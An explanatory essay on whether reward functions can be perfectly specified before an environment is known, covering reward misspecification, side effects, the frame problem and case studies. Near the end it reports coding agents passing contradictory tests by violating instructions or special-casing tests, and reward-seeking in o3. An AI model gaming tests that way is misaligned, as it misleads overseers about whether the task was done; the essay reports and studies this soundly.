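# Can a reward function be specified perfectly before the environment is known?

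## What is a reward function, and what would make one perfect?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from the numbers it receives for what it does. A reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. It assigns a number to each state the agent reaches, each step it takes, or the whole history so far, and engineers train or build the agent to make the total as large as possible. This lets the designer specify what the agent should bring about without specifying how. In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) counts this as a great advantage of the method. The designer needs to know only how to rate solutions, not how to find them, so the agent can become better at the task than any person, as happened with the board game Go in 2016.

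Reward functions are hard to write because an agent that may choose any means will find some that its designer never considered, and a rule that gives sensible rewards in the expected cases may give foolish ones in these. There is also an argument that nobody can write a perfect reward function in advance, because the designer would need facts about the agent's environment that only exploration reveals, and exploration already needs an objective to guide it. How much this argument proves depends on what "perfect" means.

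### A room with two switches

In a simple example, an agent controls a room's heating with two switches, one red and one blue. The room has two *states*, cold and warm. At each step the agent has two *actions*, pressing red or pressing blue. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. Whatever the room's current state, pressing red leaves it warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, while pressing blue leaves it warm with probability 0.2 and cold with probability 0.8. The states, actions and transition probabilities together make up the *environment*. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, such as "always press red" or "press red when the room is cold and blue when it is warm".

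Suppose the reward is 1 for each step that ends with the room warm and 0 for each step that ends with it cold. Because a task may never end, designers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, a number below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward is multiplied by 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) writes the total as the sum over all steps t of γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), where γ is the discount factor and R scores the move from one state to the next by way of an action. A room that stayed warm at every step would earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The optimal policy is to always press red, which earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, compared with 2 for always pressing blue and about 5.5 for the mixed policy starting from a cold room.

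*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) represents the preferences of a reward function's designer by a *true reward*, which ranks outcomes exactly as the designer would. The agent receives a *proxy reward*, which the designer writes or trains and which only approximates the true reward. A proxy can be a few lines of code that, for example, count the tests a coding agent passes. It can also be a neural network that engineers have fitted to people's choices between pairs of histories, a common practice in training language models.

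Their model assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy carries no further information about which environment is the real one. The designer therefore writes the proxy without knowing the real environment, while the agent knows it fully when picking the policy that maximises the proxy. This is the situation that the argument about exploration describes.

### Three standards of perfection

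By the most demanding standard, a perfect reward function ranks every whole history of the environment as the designer would. It must also rank gambles between histories this way, because an agent's choices usually determine only the probabilities of what will happen.

Some preferences admit no such function. A well-known textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto puts forward the "reward hypothesis", on which every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. As *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) recounts, Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a matching reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

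- Completeness: the designer can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not reverse their order.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Temporal γ-indifference: roughly, putting a choice off by one step shrinks its importance by the discount factor, whatever happens during that step.

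A designer who cares about the spread of possible results as well as their average breaks these rules. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that some objectives of this sort cannot be reduced to an ordinary expected total by any choice of reward. A designer with such an objective cannot specify a perfect reward, regardless of exploration. The argument about exploration matters for designers who do have a true reward.

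A much weaker requirement is that a reward function be *perfect for one environment*, meaning that every policy that maximises it there is also best by the designer's own standard. ("Every" rules out a reward of 0 for everything, which makes all policies optimal, including the worst.) Much practical work aims at something like this. *RDA* (2026) presents an automated system that takes an environment E and a learning algorithm L as given, then looks for the reward R whose resulting policy, L(E, R), scores highest against the designer's instruction. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates how to bake a cake in a particular kitchen. If the agent will work in that same kitchen, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour there are equally good. Skalse and colleagues note that the designer can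 even assign arbitrary rewards to steps that are impossible in the environment, since no policy will ever receive them.

Suppose the designer of the heated room instead writes a reward of 1 for each press of the red switch, whatever the temperature. This reward is wrong for some histories. When the agent presses red and the room stays cold, the written reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. The written reward is still perfect for this environment, because the policy that maximises it, "always press red", is also the policy that keeps the room warmest.

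An electrician then swaps the wires, so red now leaves the room warm with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.9. The states, the actions and the designer's goal stay the same. An agent that maximises the red-switch reward keeps pressing red and collects the full 10, but by the designer's standard it earns 2 on average when it could have earned 9. The reward for warmth would have led the agent to the right switch under either wiring.

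A reward function that is perfect for one environment may not be *perfect across environments*, which requires the same guarantee to hold in every environment that, for all the designer knows, might be the real one. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) formalises this by calling a reward "disentangled" with respect to a set of possible transition probabilities if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set. Being perfect for one environment gives little assurance of meeting this standard. For rewards that an algorithm infers from observed behaviour, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that agreement on the best policies in one environment guarantees nothing once the transition probabilities or the discount factor may change arbitrarily. *Partial Identifiability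 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that there is still no guarantee even when the new environment closely resembles the old one.

A reward that ranks all outcomes and gambles correctly is perfect across environments, because an environment only determines which gamble each policy amounts to. The converse nearly holds for a designer who knows very little. If any two outcomes might turn out to be the only ones available, the reward must rank every pair of outcomes correctly. Exploration matters because each fact the designer learns rules out some environments. When only one remains, being perfect across environments is the same as being perfect for that one.

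### The circularity argument

With these terms the argument can be set out in four premises.

1. A perfect reward must be right about everything the agent can bring about.
2. What the agent can bring about, and how it bears on what the designer values, depends on facts about the environment.
3. Some of these facts are unknown before exploration.
4. Exploration needs an objective of its own.

The argument is circular only if the objective in premise 4 must also be a perfect reward. In that case, the designer would need the reward to collect the facts needed to write it. If any serviceable objective is enough for exploring, the four premises describe an order of work, in which the designer explores first and writes the reward afterwards.

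One objection to Premise 1 is that a maximising agent never brings about most of the outcomes it could. The red-switch reward, for example, was wrong about failed presses but did no harm in its own room. Someone might also accept the premise but argue that a reward with small errors could be good enough. In support of the premise, Roy observes that an agent exploring a vast environment will inevitably encounter circumstances its designer did not foresee, where the same reward can become counterproductive.

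One objection to premise 2 is that designers value results, and can name a result without knowing how it comes about. Warmth was the right thing to reward under both wirings. Chess is the standard example, and the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) define its reward as 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other. A designer can write this without knowing how the opponent plays. The premise is more convincing when a new fact changes how much a result is worth. Suppose the red switch lights a gas burner, and the burner leaks. A warm room may now have gas in it or not, and a designer who rewarded warmth without knowing about the burner never specified which kind of warm room they meant.

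The third premise fails if the designer already knows enough, or can write a reward that covers every remaining possibility. The practical literature on avoiding exploration includes *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which compares ways to produce a reward function without observing any transitions. According to the paper, the existing method is to give a language model a description of the task and of what the agent can observe, and have it write the reward as a program. Such methods typically then run the agent, observe its behavior and revise the program, so they still use exploration after the first draft. Another approach accepts that the first draft will be incomplete and leaves the agent to work out the rest. In inverse reward design, for example, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true one.

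As for premise 4, an exploring agent can have an objective that contains nothing the designer wants. *CIG* (2026) studies an agent in an environment with no task reward. The agent computes its own reward from how much each transition tells it about the unknown transition probabilities, and maximises that reward.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses a small example to show why such an objective must be chosen carefully. At startup, an agent must choose permanently between two modes. "Inspection" reveals whether an alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. "Play" keeps the display running, with some values drawn at random, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. An agent that seeks observations it cannot predict has a reason to choose play, and would then learn nothing about the alarm. Objectives based on changes in the agent's beliefs do better.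 The paper proves that some of them reward every strict improvement in exploration, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. None of these objectives penalizes damage the agent does while exploring. How strongly premise 4 must be read depends on whether exploration also requires avoiding damage.

### Not knowing, and not having written it down

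The word "unknown" in premise 3 covers two conditions, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes. *Empirical uncertainty* is ignorance of the facts. The designer who does not know how the electrician wired the switches cannot find out just by thinking; somebody has to press one or ask.

*Specification uncertainty* remains when the designer knows all the relevant facts but has not yet put them into exact form. By the authors' test, a designer has no empirical uncertainty about the transition probabilities if, given enough time, they could write them out in a programming language such as Python. Before starting work, though, the designer cannot say which of the many possible programs is correct. The authors attribute both kinds of uncertainty to the designer rather than the agent, because any beliefs a designer builds into an agent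 are part of the product being judged and so cannot be the standard for judging it.

This distinction helps separate an impossible task from a very long one. If only specification uncertainty keeps the designer from a perfect reward, enough time and effort would resolve it, though the job may be too long for anyone to finish. The task isn't circular in that case, because only empirical uncertainty makes exploration indispensable. An argument for strict impossibility therefore needs premise 3 to concern empirical facts.

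Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy assume that people could in principle write down their own preferences if they had long enough. They therefore allow only specification uncertainty about the true reward, while allowing both kinds of uncertainty about the transition probabilities and the agent's starting state. Two features of their model support this assumption, but they may not hold outside it. First, the set of possible states is known from the start, so the designer has a complete list of things to have preferences about. Outside the model the list can be incomplete, as it was when it left out the leaking burner. Second, the designer's preferences already exist. A real person who has never met a certain kind of outcome may have no settled view of it yet, and more time to think may not give them one.

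### A reward is not yet a goal

Even a perfect reward function may not produce an agent that pursues what it rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The reward was correct, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the training levels, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

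Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued since 2022 that people are wrong to treat reward as a statement of the agent's goal. In the usual training methods, a reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it. An agent rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin will learn to spot and carry rubbish, but it need not come to care about the reward itself. On this view, a reward function is more like a schedule of reinforcement than a description of what is good, and there is little point in searching for one that would be safe to maximise. It would also follow that an imperfect reward function can train a good agent.

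In a recent study, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader that assigns rewards preferred a certain style of code and users or developers preferred the opposite; the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more reinforcement learning a version had been through, the more its code tended to follow the supposed grader's preferences. The models' behaviour therefore depends on their beliefs about what earns reward. This doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, because the study's definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases its grader as a means to something else. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022,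 because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

The circularity argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. According to the argument, even if the designer had an agent that maximises whatever reward it has, nobody could write the right reward in advance. From here on, "agent" means a maximiser of this kind unless otherwise stated.

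## Which facts about an environment does a reward function depend on?

Premise 2 of the circularity argument is that what a reward function must specify correctly depends on facts about the environment. The best reason to doubt that this makes rewards hard to write is that wanting is different from believing. A person can want a clean floor without knowing how vacuum cleaners work, and will still want a clean floor after learning that the vacuum cleaner is broken. If a reward function only records what its designer wants, no discovery about the environment should make it wrong.

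The standard mathematics defines the reward function separately from the environment. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, define a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent's task, as a list of five items: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function and the number of steps. Their reward function maps each state to a number and does not include the transition probabilities, so it can be replaced without changing the other four items. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on this separation. It starts with a process that has no reward function and infers one from a person's behaviour.

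A designer can use the separation by scoring outcomes and letting the agent find how to reach them, as the chess reward does. A commenter on the 2019 essay *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* defends a version of this approach. The designer then has to tell good states of the world from bad ones, and an agent with an accurate model can work out which actions lead to which states.

The essay, by Alex Turner, takes the other side, arguing that alignment is a property of a reward function in an environment, not of a reward function alone. Turner imagines a reward that gives each image from the agent's camera the score that a wise person would give it after long thought. Even this reward can go wrong, because very different situations can produce the same image. Nobody can tell from an entirely black image, for example, whether the situation is good. A summary posted under the essay describes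 a designer who wants all the blue blocks in a room gathered together and might reward the agent for seeing blue. This may work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but it fails if the agent also has a brush and blue paint. Turner has since disowned the essay for treating rewards as goals, but its argument still applies to the maximising agents assumed here.

These positions are compatible. A designer can write a reward function without mentioning the transition probabilities, but whether it is perfect for an environment still depends on them. Turner grants that when the agent can see the whole state, and the environment is finite and deterministic, some reward function has a desirable policy as its only optimal policy. That result concerns one environment at a time, so it leaves open whether the same reward function would suit another.

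### One robot in several houses

Suppose a designer wants a floor to be clean after 100 steps and gives a cleaning robot a reward of 1 for each unit of dust it collects. The floor has 30 units of dust. Collecting a unit and emptying the bin each take one step.

In the first house, the robot cannot empty its bin indoors. The highest possible total reward is 30, and every policy that earns it picks up all the dust, so the reward function is perfect for this house.

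In the second house the robot can tip its bin out onto the floor, so it can collect the same 30 units repeatedly. The highest possible total is 97, which it gets by emptying the bin three times and collecting on the other 97 steps. Emptying it only twice would limit the total to 90, and a fourth emptying would waste a step. If later rewards count for even slightly less than earlier ones, the best plan also delays each emptying as long as possible. The robot then empties its bin on steps 31, 62 and 93, picks up seven units in the last seven steps, and leaves 23 on the floor, which is worse by the designer's standard than stopping after step 30.

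The designer wants the same thing in both houses and uses the same reward, but the houses differ in an *invariant*, a fact about what cannot change or cannot be undone. In the first house, dust that leaves the floor never comes back, so the number of units collected always equals the fall in the amount of dust. The designer relied on this, perhaps without thinking about it.

The designer can fix the reward by scoring the result, so that at step 100 the robot loses 1 for each unit of dust on the floor. This works in both houses, and the designer doesn't need to know anything about the bin. Rewarding warmth worked better than rewarding the red switch for the same reason. To this extent, separating values from facts is a good reply to premise 2.

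But something has to count the dust, and if a sensor does it, the robot may be able to push the dust under a rug and earn a perfect score with all 30 units still in the house. The reward now relies on a *dependency*, a fact about what a measurement tracks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office robot rewarded for an environment free of messes, which might cover the messes with something it cannot see through, or disable its own vision. *Parenting* (2019) models the problem in a small simulated garden, where an agent has to water dry yellow plants, which then turn green. When the agent steps into a bucket of water in the garden, the whole garden looks green. A reward that counts green squares therefore tracks the number of watered plants only while the agent stays out of the bucket.

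Someone who thinks the reward function can be specified separately from the environment can answer that "minus the dust on the floor" is still the right function and only the instrument is faulty. This works in a simulation, because the program can read the true state directly. In a real house, the designer has to choose a rule that some device can compute. To choose well, they need to know how the device responds in every situation the robot can create, including those it would create only to get more reward.

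Suppose the sensor is flawless, but a vase stands between the robot and some of the dust. The reward then depends on *structure*, meaning which states exist and which routes connect them. With 100 steps, the robot has time to go round the vase, so careful and careless policies earn the same reward. This tie is enough to make the reward imperfect, because some of the maximising policies break the vase. With only 30 steps, going round would mean leaving some dust behind, so every maximising policy breaks the vase.

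The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but only after learning that the vase exists. Amodei and colleagues point out that a room may contain many similar hazards, such as electrical sockets the agent could short out and walls it could damage, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. The environment's fixed rules matter too. In another environment from *Parenting*, the agent reaches its goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, where it can never get the box out again. If the agent could also pull boxes, the same shortcut would do no lasting damage.

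A designer who scores outcomes therefore needs to know less about how the environment moves from state to state, but more about what is in it and what the instruments respond to. Whether this is easier depends on the environment. On a chessboard, the designer already knows every piece and square, and nothing off the board counts. In a house, listing everything worth protecting may be harder than learning the facts about the bin.

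Other rewards depend on a great deal of knowledge about the environment. A reward that comes only at the end gives a learning agent little guidance, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) studies how a teacher can choose such rewards to make the agent learn faster. In the first part of the thesis, the teacher already knows the optimal policy and the expected reward from each state under it, so it has in effect solved the task before writing the reward. Extra rewards don't always require this much knowledge, since potential-based shaping adds bonuses that leave the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are.

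### When is it safe to reward a pit?

A single number in a reward function can depend on the layout of the environment. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool in which a simulated agent walks on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. The grid also has two pits, the nearer of which is four steps from the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and falling into a pit gives −10. Either one ends the walk. Each step that doesn't end the walk gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95.

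Students can edit the rewards, and in one exercise they make the pits attractive. Jueng calculated that the best policy still leads to the goal if a pit is worth less than about 7.774, but leads into the pit if it is worth more.

The threshold can be worked out by hand. An agent that wandered forever would pay 0.1 on every step, which comes to 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2 after discounting. If it instead ends the walk on step k with a final reward F, it receives F and avoids all the later payments, so its total is

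−2 + (F + 2) × 0.95^(k−1).

This gives −2 + 12 × 0.95^7, or about 6.38, for the goal and −2 + (R + 2) × 0.95^3 for a pit worth R. The two are equal when R = 12 × 0.95^4 − 2, or about 7.774.

The exponent 4 is how many more steps the agent needs to reach the goal than to reach the pit. It depends on the positions of the squares and walls, so the designer couldn't work it out from their wishes alone. If a new wall lengthened the route to the goal from eight steps to twelve, the threshold would fall to 12 × 0.95^8 − 2, or about 5.96. A pit reward of 7, which is harmless in the original grid, would then send the agent into the pit.

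The tool's original value of −10 is much less sensitive. By the same formula, ending in a pit worth less than −2 is always worse than wandering forever, and ending at the goal is always better. The best policy therefore reaches the goal in any grid of this kind that has a route to it, however long, if the result of each move is certain. A designer can write −10 without seeing the map, but has to count the steps before writing 7. Premise 2 is true of both rewards, but it matters far more for 7.

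Jueng also trained agents on the edited rewards by Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each action is worth in each state. With the pit worth 20, all ten training runs produced an agent that walked into it, which was the best policy under that reward. With the pit worth 5, all ten runs again produced an agent that walked into the pit, although heading for the goal was worth more (6.38, compared with about 4.0 for the pit). The pit was closer and entering it ended the walk, so the agents rarely got far enough to learn about the goal.

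An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell a bad reward from a failure to learn, and Jueng admits to misreading the second case at first. Jueng told them apart by computing the optimal policy from the full rules of the grid. A designer without those rules would struggle even to diagnose a faulty reward.

### An older version of the problem

Researchers met a similar difficulty in the 1960s when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wanted a computer program that could prove that a plan would achieve its goal. In one example, somebody looks up a phone number and dials it. The proof failed until McCarthy and Hayes added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m properties that can change, they might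 need mn such statements. They used the term *frame problem* for the difficulty of describing what actions change without also listing everything they leave unchanged.

They noticed a second difficulty in the same example. The page with the number may be missing, the telephone system may be out of order, or the other person may suddenly fall ill. One can rule out each of these and still think of more. In his later paper *Circumscription*, McCarthy calls this the *qualification problem* and illustrates it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat rowboat. An unhelpful solver proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. On hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak.

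The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes a related difficulty, the *ramification problem*, which concerns the indirect effects of actions. For example, if a suitcase has two locks and is open only when both locks are open, then opening the left lock opens the suitcase only if the right lock is already open.

These problems roughly match the three kinds of fact in the dust example. The frame problem concerns what stays the same, the ramification problem concerns what depends on what, and the unmentioned bridge is a piece of structure. Several researchers have compared these problems to reward design. Shah and colleagues observe that designers usually specify the task and may forget to say what the agent should not do. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) likewise notes that the designer must state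 both what should change and what should not. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) says that a general solution would let designers state only what the agent should do. They could ask it to clean a dining room, for example, without adding that it should not radically rearrange the furniture.

Logicians found a solution of this kind for their own problem by letting a program assume that nothing changes unless there is reason to think otherwise. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* explains a rule that Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980. If Alice is in a room when Bob enters, the program may conclude that she is still there afterward, as long as this contradicts nothing. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion.

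Making the idea work took years. McCarthy's version had the program select accounts of events with as few abnormal changes as possible. Two researchers at Yale, Hanks and McDermott, found a counterexample in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. The theory allowed an account in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Lifschitz points out that their argument did not use Reiter's own rule, which later became the basis of working software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Default rules also help with qualifications, because a programmer can add exceptions one at a time without rewriting the rest. Philosophers still disagree about the wider question of how a reasoner could tell which facts are relevant.

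A designer could tell the agent to leave everything as it is except where the task requires a change. Most things do stay the same when somebody acts, but assuming that people want them to is less reliable. Shah and colleagues tested two such rules on a simulated robot whose task was to reach a purple door. One rule penalised any departure from the initial state, and the other penalised making states harder to reach. Both protected a vase that stood in the way. When the researchers added a toy train running along a track, the first rule led the robot to break the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, as its owner wanted. Both rules penalised fitting the battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop unless its task reward also included a reward for keeping the train running.

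Both versions of the default also depend on how someone describes the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point about logic by inventing a property, under which every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Under that description, switching off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Amodei and colleagues give an example for rewards, in which a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the state. An instruction to change nothing else is therefore incomplete until the designer specifies what counts as a change.

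The comparison is weakest on the effect of leaving something out. When McCarthy and Hayes forgot to say that the telephone stays put, they found the gap because their proof failed. A gap in a reward function produces no such warning. Shah and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, so an omitted property contributes zero. The agent then acts as though the designer did not care about that property, and it will break the vase for even the slightest gain in reward.

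A maximising agent also resembles McCarthy's unhelpful solver, who proposes crossing the river by a bridge the puzzle never mentions. Assuming that there is no bridge is reasonable when nobody has a motive to look for one, but the agent has a motive because it will use any route that increases its reward, whether or not the designer thought of it. Better prediction would not help, since even an agent that foresees perfectly that the vase will break has no reason to walk round it if the reward function leaves out the vase.

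The solutions in logic also start from a list. As *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* explains, whoever formalises a planning problem usually picks a fairly small set of properties that seem important. The default then determines what happens to each property on the list, but it doesn't cover unlisted ones, such as whether there is gas in the room with the leaking burner.

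## What has happened when designers wrote rewards for environments they only partly knew?

Invented examples about houses and grids can show how a missing fact makes a reward fail, but not how often this happens to real designers or whether more care would have prevented it. A failure that the designer could have predicted from what they already knew is better explained by carelessness, while one that only a running agent could have revealed supports the circularity argument. Many real cases fall somewhere in between, because a five-minute check would have revealed the missing fact but the designer had no reason to make it.

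### The boat that never finished

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players generally try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

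The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The researchers had missed that targets in the game come back after a boat hits them, and that three of them stand close enough together for a boat to circle. Anyone who studied the course with this risk in mind could have noticed both facts, so the failure was partly due to carelessness. In their defence, the score had probably caused little trouble with human players, who wanted to finish anyway.

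Theory also gave designers a reason for caution. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which potential-based shaping, known since 1999, would not have done. But the theory shows only that an arbitrary bonus may do harm. Whether this one did depended on the lagoon. If the targets had been spread out evenly, the same points might have led the agent round the course.

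In its post, OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations or feedback, and says that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. It does not report a repaired reward. Anyone who has watched the boat can easily think of a better reward, such as points for distance covered along the course.

### Nine rewards that were wrong on purpose

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied which mistakes matter by writing nine deliberately wrong proxy rewards for four simulators, which covered road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others replaced one measure with another, such as average speed instead of average journey time. One recorded speeds only near where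 cars merge.

For each proxy, the researchers trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the agents by the true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward. In four of these five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the others slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. This raised the average speed, since the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those trying to join. But the average journey took much longer, because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

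A designer who had tested this reward only on small networks would have seen it work. Exploring an environment with a weak agent can therefore miss facts that matter for a strong one.

No one could have identified the harmful proxies by reading them, either. In the same traffic simulator, too small a penalty for acceleration did no harm, but too small a penalty for changing lanes did. These are the same kind of mistake, so the difference must come from what the roads and the other cars allowed. This is good evidence for premise 2. The count of five is less informative, because the researchers chose the errors themselves. The count of four "harmless" proxies may also be too high, since longer training on one of them, which put too little weight on smooth flying in Riverraid, eventually lowered the true reward.

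The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, so the errors did not result from ignorance or carelessness. They also encountered a failure they had not planned. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Most of the larger agents flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score. But some exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which kept the plane safe. The researchers did not know about this bug until the agents found it.

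Pan and colleagues proposed detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one and flag abnormal behavior, rather than trying to repair their proxies.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In practice, few designers write a reward once and never revise it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also cite a review of autonomous driving research by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, in which every publication reported the same method. Designers who use trial and error already explore before they settle on a reward. Booth and colleagues also tested how well this method works.

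In one study, 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, trained an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The food and water moved whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for all twelve arrangements.

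When food and water were close together in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards had the right optimal policy, but only 14 did when food and water were as far apart as possible. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for having just one of the two problems, and −0.05 for having both. In the smaller of the two grids, the shortest route from water to food takes three steps and the longest nine. An agent that has just drunk has a 0.9³ chance, about 73%, of finishing the short walk without becoming thirsty, but only a 0.9⁹ chance, about 39%, of finishing the long one. When the walk is long, the best policy under this reward is to stay near the water and collect 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. The participant had said during the session that a positive reward for this state could have that effect.

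Ignorance of the environment does not explain these failures well. The participants knew the rules, and a reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have been correct in every arrangement. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of participants added rewards for other things. The researchers attributed most of the errors to a misunderstanding of how rewards add up. In 83% of sessions, participants rated how good each state was on its own, and only 30% of participants mentioned that an agent might collect a moderate reward repeatedly.

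Trial and error did not reliably correct this. Participants each tried about four rewards, but someone who trained only a few agents may never have seen the hardest arrangement.

The trials also led many participants to *overfit* their rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward under which agents averaged 138,092 steps without hunger over the whole of training, and submitted one under which they averaged 1,031 with the same algorithm.

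In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A reward can therefore look right after many trials because it suits the learner, even if the designer has not understood the environment. This kind of overfitting concerns how an agent learns rather than what a perfect maximiser would do, so it does not bear directly on the circularity argument.

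### Passing the tests without doing the task

The software test is probably the most widely used proxy reward today. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers train coding agents on real software projects and treat passing a set of tests as solving the task. Tests need no human judgment, so developers can run them on a very large scale. But incorrect software can also pass tests, so the reward relies on a link between passing and correctness.

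Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, deliberately altered tests to contradict the written task, for example by demanding the wrong answer to one calculation. They told agents to follow the task, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. On tasks drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time with one expected result changed, and 54% of the time with an added test that contradicted an existing one. On short, self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed 2.9% of the time.

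Stricter instructions help, though by very different amounts. The table combines results from Zhong and colleagues with later ones from Anthropic's impossible coding problems, as summarised on the web page *Reward Hacking*. The two sets of problems differ, so only the figures within a row are directly comparable.

| Model | Tasks | Looser or no instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
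| GPT-5 | Short problems, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| OpenAI o3 | Short problems, contradictory tests | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Software projects, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Software projects, contradictory tests | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |

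Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which reduced cheating almost to zero but made agents worse at the original, possible tasks. Read-only access to the tests preserved performance and stopped agents from rewriting them, but agents could still write code that detected a test and handled it differently. Giving agents the option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

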